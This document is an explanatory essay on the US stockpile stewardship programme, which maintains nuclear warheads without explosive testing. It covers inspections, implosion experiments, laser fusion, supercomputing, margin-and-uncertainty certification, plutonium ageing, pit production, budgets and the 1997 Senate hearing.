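According to a 2015 Department of Energy anniversary brochure, stewardship scientists divided the operation of a weapon into steps, studied each step with experiments and computer models, and then combined the steps in large simulation programs, known as codes. In a 1996 article on the plan, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory acknowledged that the experiments together would not be equivalent to a nuclear test, since even the most advanced would cover only a small part of the relevant physics. Simulation was therefore the only way to assess a complete weapon, and the codes had to reproduce the results of past tests before anyone could rely on them.

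The National Academies' *Overview*, the opening chapter of a 2009 review that Congress requested, points out that engineers can fully test a warhead's control systems and electronics without a nuclear explosion. Sandia can also expose equipment to X-rays and gamma rays from an accelerator called HERMES III, which reproduces some of the conditions near a nuclear explosion. These experiments replace part of what nuclear tests such as Diamond Sculls did. The nuclear explosive package, which contains the primary and the second stage, is harder to test without a nuclear explosion.

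### Inspecting old warheads

Technicians regularly withdraw some warheads from service and X-ray or dismantle them to look for damage. This surveillance began in 1958, mainly to catch manufacturing faults. Planners chose the number of inspections so that technicians would very probably find any given fault within two years, according to the National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012).

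Technicians who open 22 warheads at random will usually find a common fault but miss a rare one. If one warhead in ten has the fault, they have a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one bad warhead (1 − 0.9²²). If only one in a hundred has it, the chance falls to 20 per cent.

Faults shared by several types of warhead matter more for reliability, particularly in a small arsenal. According to Livermore's article, different types might share a material or a manufacturing process, and after deep cuts a single flaw in either could affect a larger part of the stockpile.

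Surveillance can find a crack or a patch of corrosion in a warhead part, but that alone does not show whether the warhead would still work. During the testing era, the laboratories could find out with a nuclear test in Nevada. Livermore reported that nearly half of the weapon types introduced since 1970 had needed nuclear tests after development, either to find out whether there was a problem or to fix one. The laboratories now have to answer such questions with experiments and simulation.

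Inspectors also cannot see damage that has not happened yet, so the laboratories made plutonium samples that aged faster than the pits in the stockpile. They mixed weapons-grade metal with plutonium-238, whose faster decay made radiation damage build up sooner. They then compared these samples with naturally aged metal from old weapons.

### Implosions without a nuclear explosion

The X-ray machine that Los Alamos wanted in the 1990s is called the Dual-Axis Radiographic Hydrodynamic Test facility, or DARHT. There, scientists build a full-size mock primary with another metal in place of the plutonium, set off the conventional explosive, and take X-ray pictures as it drives the metal inwards. The test is called "hydrodynamic" because metals flow like liquids under such pressure.

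DARHT takes X-ray pictures from two directions at right angles, because a distortion along the line of sight can be missed in one picture but will show up from the side. The first X-ray beam began operating in 1999, and scientists first used both beams in one of these experiments in December 2009. They can now follow the parts almost to the moment when a real weapon would explode, and compare the parts' positions with the codes' predictions.

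These experiments involve no nuclear reactions, so they provide no direct evidence about the chain reaction, boosting or the second stage. The substitute metal also does not behave exactly like plutonium, so the laboratories carry out subcritical experiments with small amounts of real plutonium at U1a, an underground complex in Nevada. Designers must then use the computer codes to connect the full-size implosions of the substitute metal with the smaller implosions of plutonium.

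The United States carried out its first subcritical experiment in 1997 and had completed 34 by August 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service. Officials plan to reach three a year by the end of the decade. One reason for doing more is that, as Reis and colleagues wrote in 2016, scientists did not have complete data on how aged plutonium behaves when high explosive drives it as it would in a pit. Subcritical experiments also exercise many of the skills needed to resume testing, so they help satisfy Clinton's third safeguard as well as his first.

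### Lasers and pulsed power

Once a primary begins to explode, its material becomes far hotter and denser than conventional explosive could make it. Two large machines produce such conditions in very small samples. The National Ignition Facility (NIF) at Livermore directs 192 laser beams at a target containing a capsule of frozen hydrogen fuel about two millimetres wide. Sandia's Z machine stores electrical energy and releases it in a brief, powerful pulse. Scientists use both to study how matter and radiation behave in these conditions, and to check the parts of the codes that model boosting, the second stage and the effects of weapons on equipment.

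JASON had expected NIF to help mainly with the second stage, but by 2012 the National Research Council also expected it to help with boosting. A fuel capsule is very different from a warhead in size and construction, though. If a code correctly predicts what happens to the capsule, scientists can be more confident in some of the code's physics, but they have not shown that a warhead will work.

NIF's early failures also showed how wrong a simulation can be. When Livermore designed the laser, the best codes indicated that a capsule would ignite, meaning that its fuel would begin a self-heating fusion burn. The laboratory opened NIF in 2009 and hoped to reach ignition within a few years, but did not succeed until December 2022. Reis and colleagues attributed the failures up to 2016 to uneven laser light and tiny flaws in the capsule, which distorted the implosion far more than scientists had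 expected. Even the plastic membrane that held the capsule in place, only 110 nanometres thick, disturbed the implosion.

The codes had made wrong predictions about an object that nobody had yet ignited with a laser. This is some reason to distrust a simulation of a warhead unlike any that designers have exploded. It is weaker evidence against simulations of existing warheads, because designers have corrected those simulations using the results of real explosions.

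### The computers

Designers already relied on computers when they could still test, but they often simplified their calculations to two dimensions by treating a weapon as symmetrical. Ageing breaks that symmetry because a crack or a corroded spot is usually off to one side, where a two-dimensional calculation cannot represent it. The laboratories therefore needed to simulate weapons in three dimensions and in fine detail, which takes far more computing power.

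In 1993 the planners estimated that they needed computers 10,000 times faster than the best then available, and about a million times faster than those the laboratories used for routine nuclear calculations. They estimated that they had ten years to get them, because the materials in the warheads were ageing and the few remaining experts with experience of underground tests were close to retirement. A 10,000-fold gain in ten years requires speed to double about every nine months. Under Moore's law, the industry's rule of thumb, speed doubled every eighteen months, which would have produced only a hundredfold gain.

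The Energy Department worked with manufacturers on massively parallel computers, which divide one calculation among thousands of processors. The goal was 100 teraflops, or 100 trillion calculations a second. Reis and colleagues write that the programme met its milestones, although the department dates the first 100-teraflop computer to 2005, twelve years after the original estimate. By 2012, according to the National Research Council, weapons designers had about 100,000 times as much computing power as in the mid-1990s.

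The current machine, El Capitan at Livermore, was the fastest in the world when it entered the public rankings in November 2024, with a measured speed of 1.742 exaflops, or 1.742 million trillion calculations a second. Its theoretical peak is 2.79 exaflops (Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, 2024). It has 44,544 processors and draws about 30 megawatts while running the benchmark (Lockwood, *El Capitan*). Its measured speed had risen to 1.809 exaflops by the November 2026 ranking (翁, 2026, *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一*). That is about 18,000 times the goal the planners set in 1993.

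The laboratories have therefore far exceeded their target for speed, but speed was only one of their difficulties. The National Academies' *Use of the QMU Methodology*, another chapter of the 2009 review, lists five reasons why the codes could not simulate a warhead accurately:

- They left out some physical processes, possibly including important ones that nobody had recognised.
- They represented other processes only crudely.
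- No computer then available could run the best physics models in enough detail.
- Scientists did not know the properties of the materials with perfect precision.
- They had few experimental results against which to check the answers.

The El Capitan supercomputer is about a thousand times faster than the best computers of 2009, which should allow much more detailed simulations. But it cannot add a physical process that scientists left out of a simulation or measure a property of plutonium.

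The reviewers were most concerned about four "knobs", the designers' term for adjustable numbers in the codes. Each represented something about a nuclear explosion that scientists did not understand well enough to calculate. Designers set the knobs so that the codes match the results of past tests and of experiments on similar devices. The reviewers wrote that the four knobs together represented the largest gap in scientific understanding of the explosion.

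In 2009 the laboratories generally simulated the primary and the second stage in separate sets of calculations. An irregularity in the pit would affect the rest of the primary calculation, but its effects would reach the second-stage calculation only if a designer carried them over. In a full test, those effects had carried over automatically.

### Margin divided by uncertainty

The laboratory directors cannot judge from the codes alone how confident to be at the yearly certification. In 2001 the laboratories began to develop a common way to express that confidence, called quantification of margins and uncertainties, or QMU. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that has run the weapons programme since 2000, made QMU the principal method for assessing and certifying warheads, according to Congress's auditing office (GAO 2006).

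Designers first identify the points in the sequence where a weapon could fail, which JASON called gates in its 2005 review of the method. At each gate, designers estimate the margin between the weapon's expected performance and the minimum it needs. They then estimate how wrong each figure could be and add the two errors to get the uncertainty. If the margin is much larger than the uncertainty, the weapon should pass the gate even if the estimates are somewhat wrong.

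The National Academies give an unclassified example of comparing a margin with its uncertainty. A detonator needs 100 volts, give or take 5, and the firing system supplies 150 volts, give or take 10. The margin is 50 volts and the combined uncertainty is 15 volts, so the ratio of margin to uncertainty is about 3.3. In the worst case, the detonator needs 105 volts and receives 140, which is enough.

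The same method can show the effect of ageing. In the following invented example, a new primary should produce at least 100 units of yield, and the second stage needs 60. The designers' estimate of each figure could be off by 8 units.

| Situation | Lowest expected yield | Yield needed | Margin | Uncertainty | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New warhead | 100 | 60 | 40 | 16 | 2.5 |
| Aged warhead, same data | 94 | 60 | 34 | 16 | 2.1 |
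| Aged warhead, better data | 94 | 60 | 34 | 10 | 3.4 |
| Better data also show that the second stage needs more | 94 | 70 | 24 | 10 | 2.4 |
| Technicians replace the old boost gas | 100 | 70 | 30 | 10 | 3.0 |

Ageing reduces the margin by 6 units, so the ratio of margin to uncertainty falls from 2.5 to 2.1. New experiments then reduce the uncertainty from 16 to 10 units, and the ratio rises to 3.4. Stewardship could in this way give designers more confidence in an old warhead than they had when it was new, even though its expected yield is lower.

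Better data can also lower the ratio. If the experiments show that the second stage needs 70 units, the ratio falls to 2.4 even though the uncertainty is smaller. The warhead has not changed, but the earlier estimate was too optimistic. The designers can then ask technicians to replace the boost gas, which in this example restores the yield to 100. In practice, the laboratories track how the ratio changes as the gas ages to decide when to replace it.

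The ratio depends heavily on how designers define uncertainty. In the detonator example, a statistician might treat the two errors as random and independent, and combine them by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. The uncertainty would then be about 11 volts instead of 15, and the same detonator would have a ratio of 4.5 instead of 3.3. In 2009 the laboratories had not agreed whether "uncertainty" meant one standard deviation or two, a difference that could double or halve a ratio.

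The National Academies also warned that very different problems could produce the same figure. In one of their hypothetical cases, loose manufacturing means that nine warheads in ten will work. In another, the warheads are practically identical, and scientists are 90 per cent sure they are right about a property of the materials. If they are wrong, every warhead fails; otherwise, all of them work. Firing two warheads at a target raises the chance of at least one success to 99 per cent in the first case but does not help in the second.

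The hypothetical cases also show what the United States gave up. Designers would learn little from a single test about a fault in one warhead out of ten, but one test could quickly settle a doubt about an assumption on which every warhead depended. Without tests, scientists have to reduce such doubts by studying the materials and improving the models, and they cannot be certain they have thought of every way a weapon could fail. The reviewers found that the laboratories' list of gates was still incomplete, and that the method would rely on the judgement of experienced designers for the foreseeable future.

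### The archive of past tests

Designers use the codes to calculate margins and much of the uncertainty, so an error in a code could make a weak warhead look sound. The National Academies call comparison with experiment "the only connection between a simulation and reality". For most of what happens after the chain reaction begins, the only experiments on full-size weapons are the 1,054 tests the United States carried out before October 1992.

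The National Academies' *QMU and the RRW Program* explains that only a small fraction of those tests are directly relevant to any one warhead. Designers check the codes against the results of these tests, including those of devices that produced an unexpected yield or none at all. The failures are valuable because designers seldom tested a weapon close to the point where it would stop working, so they know more about how well a warhead performs in normal conditions than about exactly where it would fail.

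Predictions are more reliable when past tests were similar to the case being predicted, as an invented example shows. Suppose designers can change one setting on a device, and its true yields at settings of 8, 9 and 10 are 64, 81 and 100. They test it at 8 and 10 and draw a straight line through the two results. At 9 the line predicts a yield of 82, close to the true 81. At 14 it predicts 172, when the true figure is 196, and at 4 it predicts minus 8, which is impossible. The line is accurate between the two tests but becomes unreliable further away from them, and a faster computer would not fix this because it would calculate the same line.

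Real codes contain much more physics than a straight line, so they should remain useful further from the tests, but they also become less reliable with distance. Similarly, when the National Academies studied the Reliable Replacement Warhead, a new design that Congress declined to fund, they found that the laboratories could in principle certify a new weapon without testing if it was close enough to designs already tested. The Academies preferred designs that lay between two successful tests and suggested aiming for ratios above about 3.

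Deciding what "close enough" meant was difficult because the laboratories had no agreed way to measure it. The direction of a change matters as well as its size, since a small change towards the point of failure could do more harm than a larger one away from it. A change that increases one margin can also reduce another.

The laboratories can depart from tested designs to different degrees. They can refurbish a warhead by replacing its nuclear parts with nearly identical ones, reuse a pit or second stage from another type that has been in service, or make new parts that differ somewhat from a tested design. In 2002 the National Research Council considered changes to the nuclear parts risky and advised against them. In 2012 it thought all three approaches could be feasible, provided that designers stayed within the range of designs the United States had tested and judged each case separately.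 Scientists from all three weapons laboratories now use El Capitan both to maintain old warheads and to develop the W87-1 and W93, so how close a design must be to a tested one is now a practical question.

The archive includes classified interviews that Livermore recorded in the 1990s with retiring participants in the tests, who explained how they had made important design decisions. Livermore and Los Alamos also began formally checking each other's warheads, starting with the W76, a submarine missile warhead designed by Los Alamos.

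Another country could buy or build similar equipment and still have a poorer substitute for testing. A nonproliferation analyst cited by the Congressional Research Service argued that Russia and China were at a disadvantage because they had conducted fewer tests and had much weaker computers. The point about computers has become less convincing. LineShine, a Chinese machine in Shenzhen, took first place in the public rankings in June 2026 and kept it in November at 2.198 exaflops, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). That is about 21 per cent faster than El Capitan. 翁 adds that the Shenzhen centre built LineShine without American graphics processors, which export controls prevented it from obtaining.

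LineShine's ranking shows that China can match American computing speed, but it isn't evidence about the quality of Chinese weapons codes. China has data from 45 nuclear tests and could add to it only by testing again. Russia is better placed than China because it inherited the records of 715 Soviet tests. India had exploded only one device before 1998.

A short test record is a particular problem because the codes contain adjustable numbers. A model with four such numbers can often match four measurements even if its physics is wrong, and only further measurements will reveal the error. Each nuclear test produces many measurements, so four tests provide many more than four data points. But a country with only a handful of tests still has far fewer chances to find errors in its codes, and fewer tested designs to stay close to.

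How much this matters depends on the weapon. The United States dropped a bomb on Hiroshima without having tested that design. In 1945, designers predicted the yield of the first nuclear test, which used a different design, to within a factor of two. A country content with a simple, heavy bomb and a rough idea of its yield may need few tests or none. Missile warheads are harder because designers have to get a high yield from a small, light device, which leaves less margin for error. The B83, a heavy American bomb, has a higher ratio of margin to uncertainty than any American missile warhead. A country that has run few tests would therefore find stewardship least adequate for compact thermonuclear warheads, which the United States had already tested and deployed before it stopped testing.

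## What three decades of stewardship have shown

The United States has not exploded a nuclear warhead since 1992, so the evidence on whether stewardship works is indirect. Some of it comes from outside scientists whom the government asked to examine the laboratories' work. The rest comes from predictions by the laboratories that later experiments could check.

### The outside reviews

The National Academy of Sciences' *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2002) concluded that the United States could maintain confidence in its existing warheads without testing, provided it spent enough on the right work. Much of its argument was that tests had contributed less to that confidence than people assumed. In the last decade of testing, the laboratories exploded one type of stockpiled weapon a year, and all but two of those tests used newly made units. Tests of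 new units could show that a factory had built a weapon properly, but not how age would affect it.

The committee also examined faults in deployed weapons that supporters of testing had cited in the 1980s. It found that almost all of them either could be corrected without a nuclear test or had reached the stockpile because designers had tested too little during development. The failures had all occurred within three years of a weapon's entering service, and the current warheads are far older than that. This is reassuring about the old warheads, but a designer of new ones who cannot test at all may repeat the mistake of testing too little. The committee accepted that under a ban the United States could not certify new designs with as much confidence as it had in the weapons already in service.

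Ten years later the National Research Council found that the technical means of maintaining the stockpile were better than the 2002 committee had expected. Its members knew the weapons programme well, questioned the three laboratory directors and drew on their yearly assessment letters. They worried more about routine work than about physics. Spending on surveillance had fallen from $195 million in 2007 to $158 million in 2009, and designers were not getting the data on ageing they would need. The factories had also struggled to resume production of Fogbank, a material used in the W76 warhead. Production had stopped in the mid-1990s, and by the time the laboratories needed more, the council noted, people had forgotten important parts of the process. It was not recertified until 2008, and a nuclear test would not have helped to recover it.

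The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) and the laboratories had argued for the Reliable Replacement Warhead mainly on the grounds that small changes in replacement parts might accumulate until a weapon failed. In *Lifetime Extension Program (LEP)* (2009), the published summary of its study of warhead refurbishment, JASON reported no evidence that accumulated changes had increased the risk, and expected that existing methods could keep the warheads in service for decades. Physics Today's *JASON advisers say nuclear arsenal is good to go for decades* treated this as a rejection of the case for the new warhead. The laboratory directors questioned the summary in letters that a congressman released the following March, according to Arms Control Today's *Lab Chiefs Question JASON Study Summary*.

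Less reassuringly, the summary also reports that officials had changed the military requirements for some warheads so that the laboratories could go on certifying them. JASON attributed the changes to a better understanding of how the weapons had originally performed, not to ageing. If so, some warheads may never have fully met their requirements, even when the United States could still test.

The reviewers all depended on the laboratories for much of their information, and JASON was working for the NNSA. But JASON's 2009 conclusion weakened the case for a warhead that the NNSA wanted to build, which makes it more persuasive than a finding that suited the agency would have been.

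### The yearly assessments

The directors of the three weapons laboratories and the commander of Strategic Command, the military headquarters for nuclear forces, each report every year on whether the United States needs to test. According to Miller, who went on to direct Livermore, a director prepares by questioning the team responsible for each warhead, then hearing from a team at the rival design laboratory and from an internal group assigned to challenge the first team's conclusions. A separate panel of experts advises the commander. Sandia has three independent teams check its work, according to Sandia Lab News (2025).

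No assessment has yet led to a test. How much this proves depends on whether a director who had lost confidence in a warhead would admit it. Mark Schneider, an analyst who wants the United States to resume testing, calls certification "a quasi-political exercise" and writes that people at the laboratories have developed vested interests. The directors do report problems, and in 2009 they warned that ageing and other changes would erode confidence unless surveillance improved. But such a warning also helps a laboratory ask for money, so it does not show that a director would declare the whole programme a failure. The commander is a better check, since he relies on the weapons and does not run a laboratory.

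Statements from 2026 are useful because officials had little to gain by saying that nuclear tests were unnecessary after President Trump called for them in October 2025. Admiral Richard Correll, Trump's nominee to lead Strategic Command, told senators in March that he saw no need for them, according to Navy Times' *Nominee to head US nuclear forces sees no need for warhead tests* (2026). In May the Russian news agency TASS quoted Energy Secretary Chris Wright as saying that the directors and the commander had "again certified" the stockpile as reliable.

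### How plutonium ages

When stewardship began, plutonium metal had existed for only about fifty years, and scientists knew little about how it aged. Each plutonium nucleus that decays leaves behind a helium atom and knocks neighbouring atoms out of place. Reis and colleagues recount that many experts expected the helium to collect in bubbles that would merge into larger voids, making the metal swell and lose density and strength fairly quickly. A weakened pit could reduce the yield of the primary, and the second stage fails completely if the primary produces too little energy, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Jason Releases Summary of Long-awaited Plutonium Aging Report* explains.

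The laboratories looked for this swelling in old pits and in the samples they had aged artificially with plutonium-238. Plutonium-238 has a half-life of about 88 years, compared with about 24,000 years for the main isotope in a pit. If one atom in twenty is plutonium-238, a sample accumulates radiation damage about 15 times as fast as ordinary plutonium, so four years in the laboratory cause about as much damage as sixty in a warhead. The match is imperfect because some displaced atoms gradually settle back into place, and they have less time to do so in the artificially aged sample.

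The swelling did not appear. The number of bubbles grew, but each seemed to stop expanding once the helium pressure inside balanced the strength of the surrounding metal. Other properties changed smoothly with age. In 2006 Los Alamos and Livermore estimated that most pits would last at least 85 years. JASON reviewed their work and put the minimum at more than 100 years for most types of primary, with remedies available or under way for the others (quoted by SRS Watch, a group that monitors one of the NNSA's sites). Plutonium metal had not existed for even 85 years, so both estimates depended heavily on the artificial samples and on simulation.

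JASON was more cautious when it returned to the subject in a short letter, *Pit Aging* (2019). The group saw no impending problem but complained that the laboratories had not given research on ageing enough priority. It also warned that the codes might be "out of their domain of validity" when designers applied them to old pits. It urged the government to restore its ability to make pits "as expeditiously as possible", because the factories would take a long time to build.

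Congress then asked for a fuller study, which JASON completed in March 2026. When the Union of Concerned Scientists requested the unclassified summary, the NNSA blacked out all of it, according to the group's *NNSA Fully Redacts Vital Documents on Nuclear Weapon Cores* (2026). The agency released the summary in August. According to JASON's *Plutonium Aging* (2026), tests before 2010 had shown no deterioration that mattered to a weapon, but scientists later saw some effects of aging in both naturally and artificially aged samples. These changes are gradual and do not "call into question present weapons performance". The laboratories expect to have updated assessments for each type of weapon by 2030, although they are waiting for a delayed machine that will take X-ray pictures of imploding plutonium.

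The plutonium research is one of the better arguments for stewardship. Scientists identified a specific way the warheads might fail, looked for it and did not find it. They kept looking and found smaller changes that nobody had detected at the time of the 2006 estimates. A full nuclear test of one old pit would have shown whether that pit still worked, but not how long the others would last.

### The dispute over new pits

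The United States stopped making plutonium pits in quantity in 1989, when its factory at Rocky Flats in Colorado closed. Los Alamos made 31 for the W88 warhead between 2007 and 2011, according to *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are 'Aging Slowly'* (Liang, 2026). The laboratories certified these pits without a nuclear test, so they can reproduce at least one tested design. Congress now requires the capacity to make 80 a year.

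The NNSA wants to produce pits faster. Its administrator told a House subcommittee in April that Los Alamos would make at least 100 pits by the end of 2028 and later more than 60 a year (Williams, 2026, *Testimony Statement of The Honorable Brandon M. Williams*). A second plant is under construction at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. Its main building alone will cost $23.5 billion, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA sets $23.5 billion baseline for SRPPF main building* (2026).

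Critics argue that ageing does not justify this. In *The US government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits*, Spaulding and Asplund (2026) note that the pits in the stockpile are about 37 to 48 years old and argue that the new JASON study supports neither 80 pits a year nor the 205 in some plans. JASON still recommends being able to make pits, but only because they "may be needed" if ageing causes trouble later.

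The best technical argument for building new pits early is that the existing ones were all made within about eleven years, so they will expire at nearly the same time. Suppose the United States wants to keep 4,000 warheads and can make 80 pits a year from 2035. If pits last 100 years, the youngest will expire in 2089, by which time the factories will have made 4,320 replacements. If they last only 85 years, the youngest will expire in 2074, and the factories will have made 3,120, 880 too few. With 2,000 warheads, 80 a year would be enough in either case.

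The need for new pits therefore depends on how long the old ones last and how many warheads the government wants to keep. Neither factor explains the hurry to make 100 by 2028, which Williams attributed to the Pentagon's present and future requirements, which include new and modified warheads.

### What the laser shows about the models

Laser fusion gave the laboratories' codes a harder test, because experiments could plainly show that a prediction was wrong. A National Academy of Sciences report in 1997 said that ignition at NIF, the Livermore laser, appeared likely, although Miller cites a colleague who recalled that the reviewers privately thought the chance was about even. The National Research Council's 2012 report described a campaign to achieve ignition within two years. Livermore did not achieve ignition until December 2022. By April 2025, a capsule had released 8.6 megajoules, about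 four times the energy the laser delivered to the target.

Miller sees this success as a reason to trust stewardship, because the researchers used the same combination of simulation, measurement and materials science. But they could fire the laser, find that the code was wrong, change the capsule and fire again. Stewards can test parts of a warhead this way, but not a complete one. The laser's success is therefore better evidence for the codes for existing warheads, which designers have also corrected repeatedly, than for simulations of an unfamiliar one.

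The weapons codes have also improved. Since the 1960s, Livermore's simulations of nuclear tests had seemed to violate the conservation of energy, and designers did not know why. Miller reports that new theory, better simulations and experiments resolved the discrepancy. He adds that designers have replaced some of the adjustable numbers in the codes with physics based on data, and that one simulation can now often match the tests of a whole category of warheads with little adjustment. No single approach can yet reproduce every American test. Most of the supporting evidence is classified, so outsiders can verify little of this progress.

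Miller considers overconfidence the main risk at the laboratories. He worries that the people who judge the warheads may not know the limits of their knowledge, and NIF's missed deadlines make that worry reasonable.

### The case for testing the finished weapon

Schneider objects to the lack of testing itself, regardless of any particular fault. In a September 2025 paper that Miller quotes at length, Schneider writes that "virtually nothing is put into service without testing the finished product". Engineers cannot test a dam until it breaks, but they can break a scale model and build the dam much stronger than it needs to be. The zero-yield standard forbids even a working scale model of a nuclear weapon. Schneider argues that stewardship is, in most cases, like putting a new aircraft into service without ever flying it.

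Miller replies that the United States never tested its nuclear weapons in the way it tests aircraft. It very rarely exploded a stockpiled weapon in conditions like those of military use. It ran too few tests to calculate reliability statistically, and instruments outside the device could measure its yield but reveal few details of what had happened inside. Experts always relied on judgement to certify the weapons, with tests as one source of evidence among several.

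This reply shows that Schneider expects too much of testing, but stewardship may still not be as good, because a successful test could rule out many serious errors at once. His comparison with aircraft is weaker for the current stockpile, because the United States exploded versions of those designs before 1992. A refurbished warhead is more like an old aircraft that flew successfully and has since had new parts. The comparison fits a warhead much better if its nuclear parts differ from anything the United States has tested.

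In March 1992, Miller told Congress that the country was not ready for significantly tighter limits on testing. He now believes that the laboratories have found other ways to meet their responsibilities, but he helped to create the stewardship programme and so has an interest in its reputation. He has proposed a new outside review with access to all the classified data, which by his account would be the first since 1999. That review would test his opinion better than another exchange of unclassified papers.

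Schneider also claims that tests would be cheaper, and that one year's operating costs for the laser would pay for enough of them to assure the stockpile. Miller puts those operating costs at about $400 million. The United States spent $548 million on testing in 1985 (about $1.65 billion in 2025 money), and Miller expects a new programme to cost substantially more. Most of this would add to the cost of stewardship, because the laboratories would still need to inspect the warheads.

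### Maintaining weapons or improving them

Disarmament groups have long made the opposite complaint, that stewardship works too well. *Laboratory Testing in a Test Ban/Non-Proliferation Regime* (Veiluva, Burroughs and colleagues, 1995), a paper for the Western States Legal Foundation and Greenpeace, argued that the new laboratory facilities would let the nuclear powers go on developing weapons after a ban. There was good evidence that the United States intended to keep that ability, since the Pentagon's 1994 review of nuclear policy required the Energy Department to "maintain capability to design, fabricate and certify new warheads" without underground tests.

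Keeping that capability is different from using it. Current programmes, most of which Williams described in his testimony, range from upkeep to new weapons:

| Kind of work | Programme | Purpose and progress |
|---|---|---|
| Refurbishment | W88 Alt 370 | Upgrades a submarine missile warhead; last unit finished in December 2025 |
| Refurbishment | W80-4 | Extends the life of a cruise missile warhead; first complete unit due in 2027 |
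| Modified warhead | B61-13 | Gives a bomb more use against hard and large-area targets; first unit finished in May 2025 |
| Modified warhead | W80-5 | Arms a future sea-launched cruise missile; in development |
| Modified warhead | W87-1 | Arms a land-based missile; first unit due in the early 2030s |
| New warhead | W93 | Arms a submarine missile; production due to start in the mid-2030s |
| New concepts | Rapid and Advanced Capabilities | Includes work on hitting deeply buried targets; prototypes intended within two years |

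The B61-13 shows that a government can gain military options without testing. Work on the bomb is already well advanced, and NNSA (2026) announced in September that a plant in Tennessee had made all the sealed units that contain its second stage. In 2002, the National Academy of Sciences committee anticipated this kind of improvement, observing that the United States could put tested nuclear parts into new delivery systems. The National Research Council thought in 2012 that designers could modify nuclear parts if they stayed close to tested designs, and its view also applied to the other established nuclear powers.

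Stewardship has not yet produced wholly new nuclear designs. Miller compares the products of past refurbishment programmes to a restored 1980s Chevrolet, and says the laboratories are only now beginning to consider designs that differ in some details from tested ones. These would have much the same size, weight and yield as existing warheads. The disarmament groups were right that stewardship would permit improvement, but for thirty years the improvements were mostly to accuracy, safety, electronics and delivery rather than to the nuclear explosive itself.

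Some critics also argue that new designs will be unreliable without tests. Coghlan (2026), in *Nuclear Watchdog Sues for Plutonium Pit Production “Special Study”*, writes that all future pits are for new designs, which might reduce confidence in the stockpile or prompt the United States to resume testing. This argument is in tension with the older criticism that laboratory work can replace tests in developing weapons. They can both be true if designers can confidently make modest changes without tests but not large ones, which is roughly what the outside reviewers found.

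American policy has begun to favour larger changes. Williams told Congress that the NNSA would "no longer be defined solely as a scientific stewardship organization" and would concentrate on producing weapons. In the inequality at the start, demand for unfamiliar warheads raises the share of testing's value that stewardship cannot replace.

### What it costs now

In 1993, planners expected stewardship to cost $4 billion to $5 billion a year. The NNSA's weapons budget is now several times as large, but much of it pays for factories and new warheads. The figures below come from the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026) and cover fiscal years, which begin in October.

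| Weapons budget, billions of dollars | Enacted for 2026 | Requested for 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Research, technology and engineering | 3.31 | 4.57 |
| Maintaining and modernising warheads | 5.91 | 6.46 |
| Modernising production | 5.33 | 8.79 |
| Infrastructure and operations | 3.35 | 4.76 |
| Security, transport and other costs | 2.49 | 2.87 |
| Total | 20.38 | 27.44 |

A separate law provided another $3.89 billion for weapons work, most of which the NNSA planned to commit in 2026. Congress had not settled the 2027 budget by July, when the House Appropriations Committee proposed giving the whole agency 17 per cent less than it had requested.

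The research line comes closest to the cost of replacing tests. For 2027 it includes $910 million for simulation and computing, $914 million for laser fusion and related work, and $1.5 billion for the experiments and analysis behind the assessments. It also includes $499 million for rapid development of new capabilities, so even this line is not purely stewardship. It leaves out surveillance and the factories that make replacement parts, both of which the United States would need even if it resumed testing. The 2027 request also includes $4.9 billion for pit production, but JASON's findings on ageing do not yet make that work urgent.

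## American acceptance put to the test: the 1999 Senate vote and the 2025–2026 dispute

The United States has reconsidered its acceptance of the test ban twice. The Senate voted on the treaty in 1999, when the stewardship programme was six years old and most of its large machines were unfinished. President Trump ordered new tests in October 2025, although the programme was well established and the officials responsible for the warheads saw no need for explosive tests. If the quality of the substitute for testing decides whether a leader keeps to a ban, the United States should have accepted the ban much more firmly in 2025 than in 1999.

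### The hearing of October 1997

Clinton sent the treaty to the Senate in September 1997. A month later Thad Cochran, a Mississippi Republican, chaired a hearing on whether stewardship could replace testing. The published record, *Safety and Reliability of the U.S. Nuclear Deterrent* (Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs, 1997), includes letters from the directors of Livermore and Los Alamos answering questions from Jon Kyl, another Republican.

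James Schlesinger, who had argued for tests in O'Leary's review four years earlier, testified first. He thought confidence in the warheads would inevitably decline and that stewardship could only slow the decline. The weapons would outlive their expected shelf life of about 20 years, replacement parts would never be quite identical to the originals, and the new machines would not be ready for a decade. He also complained that officials had asked the laboratories how best to sustain confidence once testing was over, instead of how to maximise it. The answer to the second question, he said, would have been occasional tests of one or two kilotons.

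Robert Barker, a former weapons designer then working at Livermore, objected that the moratorium had kept the laboratories from checking improved computer predictions against new nuclear tests. In the late 1980s Congress had told the Energy Department to make the stockpile less dependent on testing, and the laboratories had planned to improve their predictions and complete these checks before the country gave up testing. Livermore's fusion laser was due to open in 2003, eleven years after the last nuclear test. Scientists could compare their codes with old test results, but they could not design a laser experiment and a nuclear test to be run side by side.

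Both directors had just certified their warheads for a second year. Bruce Tarter of Livermore wrote that he still had confidence in them. Siegfried Hecker of Los Alamos wrote that confidence had "decreased somewhat" without tests, though he found the decline manageable because the weapons were well tested and experienced designers were still working. Both thought some tests would help, and Tarter put the smallest useful test of a weapon's performance at 500 tons, the limit the Pentagon had wanted in 1995. But neither wanted to replace stewardship with a few tests. Hecker thought this would reduce confidence in the long run because scientists would understand the weapons less well.

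Kyl also asked why Livermore had abandoned its long-held view that testing was essential. Tarter replied that the view had not fundamentally changed, but that the laboratory's job was now to maintain old warheads. He still thought he probably could not certify an entirely new one without tests.

Cochran reported that his staff had spoken to senior officials at the laboratories and the Energy Department, nearly all of whom would have preferred to delay joining the treaty until stewardship was more mature. One told the staff, "There is no guarantee that stockpile stewardship will work." A sceptical chairman's staff chose these anonymous remarks, but they are close to what Hecker wrote under his own name.

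Carl Levin, a Michigan Democrat, thought the sceptics were setting the wrong standard. He told Barker that everyone agreed tests would add confidence, so the Senate had to decide whether confidence was adequate without them. Barker testified that Victor Reis had asked several groups of eminent scientists whether the programme would succeed, and that most of them gave it a better than even chance if it was fully funded. Clinton had reserved the right to withdraw from the treaty if the programme failed, but Barker doubted that a president would use it, because withdrawing would reveal a serious fault in the American arsenal to the world.

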